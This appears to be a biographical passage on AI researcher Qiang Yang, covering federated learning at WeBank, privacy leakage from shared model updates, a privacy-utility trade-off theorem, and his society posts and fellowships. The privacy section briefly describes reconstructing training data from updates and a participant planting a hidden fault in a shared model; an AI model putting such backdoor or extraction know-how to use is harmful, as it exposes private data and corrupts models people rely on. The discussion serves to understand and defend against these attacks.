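WeBank announced several partnerships in 2019. In May it opened a joint laboratory with HKUST, its existing partner in work on risk monitoring and anti-money laundering. It also signed a memorandum with the Beijing branch of the reinsurer Swiss Re. The announcement listed better pricing and new insurance products as hopes but included no results. In December WeBank added agreements with Tencent Cloud and with Mila, the Montreal AI institute founded by Yoshua Bengio. The invoice pilot is better evidence of practical use than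 any of these agreements, because WeBank used federated learning in it to build a credit-rating model.

### Yang's case for federated learning

Yang's most recent argument is about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. In *Federated Agent Optimization* (October 2026), Yang, Kou and colleagues point out that companies' agents build up useful experience as they work. Agents at different companies often face similar problems, but their records contain customer data and business secrets. The researchers want agents to learn from each other without exchanging those records, as a step toward "trustworthy" systems.

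They argue that ordinary federated learning is not enough for this, because an agent's ability depends on its memory, its tools, the way it judges success, and the rules and skills it has written down, as well as on its model. They propose sharing selected lessons from any of these to improve performance and reduce leakage and communication. As a condition for taking part, no company's agent should end up worse than it would have been on its own. The paper is mostly a framework and a research agenda, so whether companies could meet that condition in practice remains open.

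At the opening of PolyU's AI academy in December 2025, Yang said that developers had nearly used up the public data for training language models and that privacy was a second bottleneck, according to notes by an attendee, Quality Alchemist's *PolyU Academy for Artificial Intelligence (PAAI) Inauguration & International Forum on AI* (2025). Yang proposed combining pretraining, transfer learning and federated learning as one solution, and also discussed making models forget unwanted knowledge and adding watermarks that show where a model came from. PolyU's *Prof. Yang Qiang gave an in-depth presentation on federated learning* (2025) summarises a talk from five months earlier, in which Yang described linking large language models to specialised models in particular fields, and using federated learning in finance and scientific research.

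The core argument has changed little since the WeBank years: useful data are scattered, the law restricts moving them, and federated learning lets their owners cooperate anyway. Yang made the same case in *An Introduction to Federated Learning* in 2021, with European, Californian and Chinese laws as examples. The 2019 paper welcomed such laws as helping to build "a more civil society", but noted that they would create difficulties for AI. It also expressed hope that AI developers would focus less on raw performance and more on lawful ways of combining data.

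### What shared updates can reveal

The main objection to federated learning is that storing data locally does not keep them secret, because a model update depends on the data that produced it. Suppose a bank updates a linear model using one customer, whose income is 2 and debts are 5 in some unit, and the model's error is 0.3. The update signal for each weight is the error times the matching figure, so 0.6 for income and 1.5 for debts. The signal for the constant term is the error itself, 0.3. Anyone who sees all three numbers can divide the first two by the third to recover the customer's income and debts.

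Private data is harder to extract from the updates of many customers, but it can still leak. McMahan and colleagues had already warned that in some language models an update could show exactly which words someone had typed. Later researchers recovered training images from the updates of neural networks, in some cases matching the originals pixel for pixel. Their attack starts with a made-up image and keeps adjusting it until it would produce the same update as the real one.

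The 2019 paper is inconsistent about whether Google's training process protects data. Yang and colleagues say in one passage that the process ensures "there is no data leakage", but in another they cite the same Google paper as an example of work that shares updates with no security guarantee. They also describe attacks in which a participant works out whether a particular record was in the training data, or plants a hidden fault in the shared model.

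Several defences exist, but all have drawbacks. Adding random noise to updates hides individual records but makes the model less accurate. Encryption can let a server add up the updates without reading any one of them, but this requires a great deal of extra computing and communication for models with billions of parameters. Withholding part of the model from the other participants leaves them less to attack, though its outputs can still reveal information.

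### The "no free lunch" reply

Yang's group responded by accepting the problem and trying to measure it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, with Yang as corresponding author, define privacy leakage by how much an attacker's beliefs about the private data change after seeing what the participants exchange. Utility loss is how much worse the shared model performs because of the protection. They prove that

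a × (privacy leakage) + b × (utility loss) ≥ c,

where c is greater than zero. The values of a, b and c depend on the data, the attack and the method of protection. If a and b were both 1 and c were 0.2, for example, a system with leakage of 0.05 would have a utility loss of at least 0.15. Designers can choose where to accept the loss, but they cannot bring both to zero.

The theorem excludes models that work equally well at almost every setting of their parameters, because noise could then hide the data without reducing utility. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) extends the result to efficiency, showing that in certain scenarios no method can make leakage, utility loss and efficiency loss all negligible at once. The extended result covers encryption, which can preserve accuracy but slows training.

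Although the theorem responds to the objection, it also supports a good deal of it. The 2019 paper said that federated learning "fully protects data privacy" in a retail example, which is hard to maintain after the 2022 result. A more modest claim remains, that federated learning exposes less than pooling the data and lets participants decide how much leakage to accept. Even this depends on knowing the size of c in a real system. The trade-off hardly matters if c is tiny, but if it is large, a bank may have to choose between a safe model and a useful one. Zhang and colleagues also assume that attackers follow the procedure and only try to infer what they can, so the theorem does not cover participants who sabotage the training.

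The 2026 paper on agents includes the trade-off in its definition of the problem. An organisation can cap leakage, for instance to comply with a regulation, and then look for the best performance within that limit. One proposed measure of leakage compares the success rate of the best attack with and without the shared material. If an attacker could recover a record 2% of the time without it and 12% with it, the leakage would be 10 percentage points.

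Yang and colleagues acknowledge that agents increase the risk of exposing private data. An attacker has to reconstruct data from a numerical update, but a written lesson from an agent's memory might contain a customer's details word for word.

### PolyU and two company boards

Yang joined PolyU on 1 April 2025 as its first chief AI officer and a chair professor in the Department of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. PolyU also lists Yang as director of its Research Institute for Federated Learning. The professorship is half-time, which leaves room for other work. China Mobile's 2025 report also lists Yang as a chair professor at HKUST's Guangzhou campus and a fellow of an institute at Lingnan University in Hong Kong.

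Yang has been on China Mobile's board since May 2018 as an independent non-executive director, meaning one with no ties to the company that could compromise their judgement. Yang chairs the nomination committee and sits on the audit and remuneration committees. China Mobile had just over a billion mobile customers at the end of 2025.

Yang's other board seat is at Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models that listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, dated 31 August, names him as an independent non-executive director and a member of the audit committee. China Mobile's report describes him only as a "non-executive director" of the company, which it lists under its earlier English name, Knowledge Atlas. Z.AI's description is more reliable because it lists its independent directors separately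 from the other non-executives. In the first half of 2026, Z.AI's revenue rose fivefold to RMB954 million, but it lost RMB2.07 billion.

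## IJCAI presidency, journal editorships and fellowships

Alongside his university and company jobs, Yang held posts in the societies that run AI's main conferences and journals. The most senior was president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), from 2017 to 2019.

### President of IJCAI

IJCAI is a non-profit corporation that dates from 1969 and was first incorporated in California. It runs the conference of the same name and publishes the proceedings, according to HKUST's *Prof. Qiang Yang Elected as IJCAI President for 2017-2019* (2017). A board of trustees governs it, and most trustees serve because they have run or will run a conference. Each conference has a conference chair, who is responsible for the whole event, and a programme chair, who organises the reviewing and selection of papers. Both join the board years before their conference. IJCAI's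 *Current Trustees* lists the two chairs for 2028 as board members since 2025.

The president heads this board for two years and then normally stays for another two as past president. The president leads the organisation across several conferences, while the chairs run each one.

Yang joined the IJCAI board in 2011 as the future programme chair of the 2015 conference in Buenos Aires. An older IJCAI list gives 2017 as the end of his term as trustee, but he stayed on the board until 2021 because he became president. He succeeded Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who had been conference chair in Buenos Aires. Two of Yang's co-authors from his planning research also served as president: Craig Knoblock from 2011 to 2013, and Fahiem Bacchus immediately after Yang. Among the presidents IJCAI lists from 1993 onwards, Yang was the second with an address in Asia, after Hiroaki Kitano of Sony in Tokyo.

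Yang was president of IJCAI from 2017 to 2019, though some biographies also give the dates as 2019–2021. His HKUST page has the later dates in the opening biography and the earlier ones further down. PolyU has the same contradiction, in such similar wording that one text probably derives from the other. IJCAI's *Former Trustees serving on the Executive Committee* lists Yang as president for 2017–2019, and its *Other Former Officers* lists Bacchus for 2019–2021. HKUST's November 2017 announcement of Yang's election also gives the earlier dates. The later dates probably come from confusing his presidency with the two years he spent on the board after stepping down.

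It is harder to find out what Yang did as president, because IJCAI's lists of officers don't record decisions. The biggest change of the period, the move to annual conferences, came before his presidency. IJCAI had met every other year since 1969, but it has had chairs for every year from 2016 on, so the Buenos Aires conference was the last on the old schedule. The chairs for 2016 joined the board in 2013, so the trustees had settled on the extra conference by then, when Yang was a trustee but not yet president.

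IJCAI lists Chengqi Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney as "Sponsorship Officer General" from 2017 until 2023, and lists nobody in the post before him. The post may have been new, but the lists don't show whether Yang had anything to do with it.

### Two new journals

Yang was also the first editor-in-chief of two journals, *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* (TIST) and *IEEE Transactions on Big Data*. An ACM editor-in-chief is fully responsible for a journal's editorial management, according to CUHK's *Prof. Tao Yufei Elected ACM Transactions on Database Systems Editor-in-Chief*. The first editor of a new journal must also settle what it will cover, recruit other editors, and persuade researchers to submit good papers before the journal has a reputation.

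Yang dates his editorship of TIST from 2009 to 2015. The first issue came out on 22 October 2010, so the preparations took at least nine months. *Introduction to ACM TIST* (2010), Yang's editorial for that issue, cites only one work, a 2009 article in which Moshe Vardi asked whether computing researchers were right to rely so heavily on conferences. Conference papers are short, and reviewers usually accept or reject them in a single round, whereas journals have room for a full account of a system and give authors time to revise it. The citation suggests that Yang wanted TIST to address this problem as well as the lack of an ACM journal for AI systems and their applications.

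The first issue also included a special issue on AI in social computing and cultural modelling. University of Utah's *Table of contents for issues of ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems* shows that Dana Nau, Yang's doctoral supervisor, was one of the two people who introduced it. By 2024 TIST was publishing six issues a year. HKUST has called the journal one of ACM's most cited of recent times but gave no figures.

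The second journal, *IEEE Transactions on Big Data*, was meant to bring together research on very large datasets, which was spread across many fields with their own journals. Its planned scope included analysis, visualisation, infrastructure, standards, security, privacy and legal questions, according to HKUST's *Prof Qiang YANG Appointed the Editor-in-Chief of IEEE Transactions on Big Data* (2014). By 2019, nine IEEE societies and councils supported it, including those for communications, signal processing, sensors and vehicle technology.

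The first issue is dated March 2015, but *Welcome to the IEEE Transactions on Big Data* (2015) was published on 14 September, so the journal evidently started about six months late. Yang's *Introduction to the IEEE Transactions on Big Data* (2015) took up 14 pages of that issue. The journal then relied a good deal on special issues, in which guest editors collect papers on one subject. IEEE Computer Society's *TBD Editorials and Guest Editorials* lists 14 guest editorials up to the end of 2019, on subjects such as urban computing, biomedical data and cyber security. The journal has now published more than 400 papers.

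Yang's HKUST page lists this editorship as ending in 2020. The IEEE Computer Society's *Call for Applications and Nominations for Editor-in-Chief* gives 1 January 2020 as the start of the successor's term, and the outgoing editor's farewell message is in the first issue of that year. Yang therefore served five years, from the start of 2015 to the end of 2019. The successor could also serve up to five years, with a three-year term and one two-year renewal.

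Yang was also an associate editor of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* from 2005 to 2020 and of AAAI's *AI Magazine* from 2012 to 2020.

### Conferences and societies

Yang's main posts in data mining were with the ACM group that runs the annual KDD conference. He was the conference's programme co-chair in 2010 and its general chair in 2012, when it met in Beijing, and he chaired the group's China chapter from 2016 to 2022. He also co-chaired the 2013 conference on recommender systems in Hong Kong.

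The US-based Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs the other large general AI conference. Its members elected Yang to the executive council in 2016, and he served until 2020, according to his own page. He then chaired the 2021 AAAI conference, which was planned for Vancouver but moved online during the pandemic.

Yang has been president of the Hong Kong Society of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics since 2018. IEEE's *Bio Prof Yang* also lists an honorary vice-presidency of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI).

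Some minor entries in these biographies are unreliable. Different HKUST pages give 2009 and 2010 as the year Yang chaired a conference on intelligent user interfaces, and list him as either general co-chair or programme co-chair of the IEEE's 2013 big data conference.

### Fellowships

Eight societies and academies have elected Yang a Fellow, a membership grade that recognizes notable contributions. The grade is selective, though some societies elect many more people than others. The IEEE elects fewer than one in 1,000 of its members each year, according to HKUST's *Professor Qiang Yang Elected IEEE Fellow*. The International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) elects at most 0.25% of its members every two years, or about one in 800 a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) elected 701 Fellows in 2012, two of them from Hong Kong institutions, according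 to HKUST's *Prof Qiang YANG Honoured with AAAS Fellowship*. ACM elected 54 Fellows in 2017, including Yang, who was the first from HKUST's faculty to become an ACM Fellow, according to HKUST's *Prof. Qiang YANG Elected as ACM Fellow*.

The evidence for the stated reasons varies. AAAI publishes its own list with citations. KDnuggets' *Jiawei Han, Qiang Yang elevated to IEEE Fellows* (2008) reproduces the IEEE's wording, and HKUST's *Prof Qiang YANG Elected as Fellow of the International Association of Pattern Recognition* gives the reason for the IAPR award. The reasons for the two Canadian academies come from Study China, a website for prospective students. Yang's HKUST page and PolyU's profile both list the CAAI fellowship, but only the HKUST page gives a date.

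| Year | Society | Stated reason | Source of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IEEE | Understanding and application of intelligent planning, learning and data mining | KDnuggets |
| 2012 | AAAS | Data mining, learning and planning, including "theory, applications, and services" | HKUST |
| 2012 | IAPR | Data mining and transfer learning | HKUST |
| 2013 | AAAI | Research on AI planning, data mining and case-based reasoning, and their practical applications | AAAI |
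| 2017 | ACM | Artificial intelligence and data mining | HKUST |
| 2019 | CAAI | None given | – |
| 2021 | Royal Society of Canada; Canadian Academy of Engineering | Transfer learning, federated learning, planning and case-based reasoning | Study China |

The fellowship citations lag Yang's research by some years. The IEEE, AAAS and AAAI citations mention planning, although Yang had largely moved on to learning from data by then. Before 2021, only the IAPR citation mentions transfer learning. Federated learning first appears in the citations for the Canadian fellowships, when Yang had been working on it for about three years.

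These fellowships are mainly honours for research, but service can help a candidate. AAAI looks for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years, and its selection committee also considers leadership in AAAI or similar organisations. By 2013 Yang had been an IJCAI trustee for two years and had founded TIST, which may have helped him, though his citation mentions only research and applications. IAPR considers service to the association as well as science, and its citations can mention both. Keiichi Abe's, from 1998, names "structural pattern recognition" and "service to IAPR". For Yang's election, HKUST gives only research as the reason. The word "services" in the AAAS citation may refer to professional service, which would make the AAAS fellowship the only one in the table with service among its stated reasons.

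### Was Yang the first Chinese AAAI Fellow?

Many biographies describe Yang as the first Chinese AAAI Fellow. The claim goes back to 2013 and has several versions, some better supported than others.

In June 2013 HKUST's *Prof Qiang YANG Honoured the 1st AAAI Fellowship in Greater China* (2013) called Yang the first AAAI Fellow in Greater China, which usually means mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. That September Huawei, where Yang then ran Noah's Ark Lab, added that he was "first among Chinese Scientists worldwide". A blog's copy of another Huawei announcement, *Huawei's Dr. Qiang Yang Honored as the First Chinese AAAI Fellow* (2013), instead calls him "the first Chinese national" to become a Fellow.

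AAAI's list of Fellows starts with the first elections in 1990 and gives each Fellow's employer at the time of election. Nobody elected before Yang in 2013 worked at an institution in Greater China, so HKUST's version is correct. Chih-Jen Lin of National Taiwan University followed in 2014, and Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University in 2016.

The list of AAAI Fellows supports only the claim that Yang was the first Fellow at an institution in Greater China. The two broader versions remain unproven, since AAAI doesn't record nationality or ancestry, and neither can be inferred from a Fellow's having an employer in the United States or Europe. Huawei cited no evidence and had an obvious interest in publicising the head of its new lab.

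Several planning researchers who co-authored work with Yang became AAAI fellows before he did: Nau in 1996, James Hendler in 1999, Knoblock and Subbarao Kambhampati in 2004, and Bacchus in 2006.

### Awards for service

Two of Yang's awards are explicitly for service. The first was the 2017 distinguished service award from SIGKDD, the ACM group behind the KDD conference, which he received at that year's conference in Halifax, Canada. The award is for work such as running societies and conferences, educating students and professionals, and funding research. HKUST's *Prof. Qiang Yang Received 2017 SIGKDD Service Award* lists the conferences Yang had chaired and the two journals he had founded as examples of his service. In 2017 he also chaired SIGKDD's committee for test-of-time paper awards, IJCAI's award committee, and the IEEE's committee for awards to promising young AI researchers.

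The second is IJCAI's Distinguished Service Award, which Yang received in 2023, two years after he left the board. His HKUST page and PolyU's profile both list the award without giving a reason, but it was probably for his ten years as a trustee, including his presidency.

According to the same two biographies, Yang was inducted into the alumni hall of fame of the University of Maryland's computer science department in 2017. The honour recognises a former student's career, so it doesn't fit neatly under research or service.
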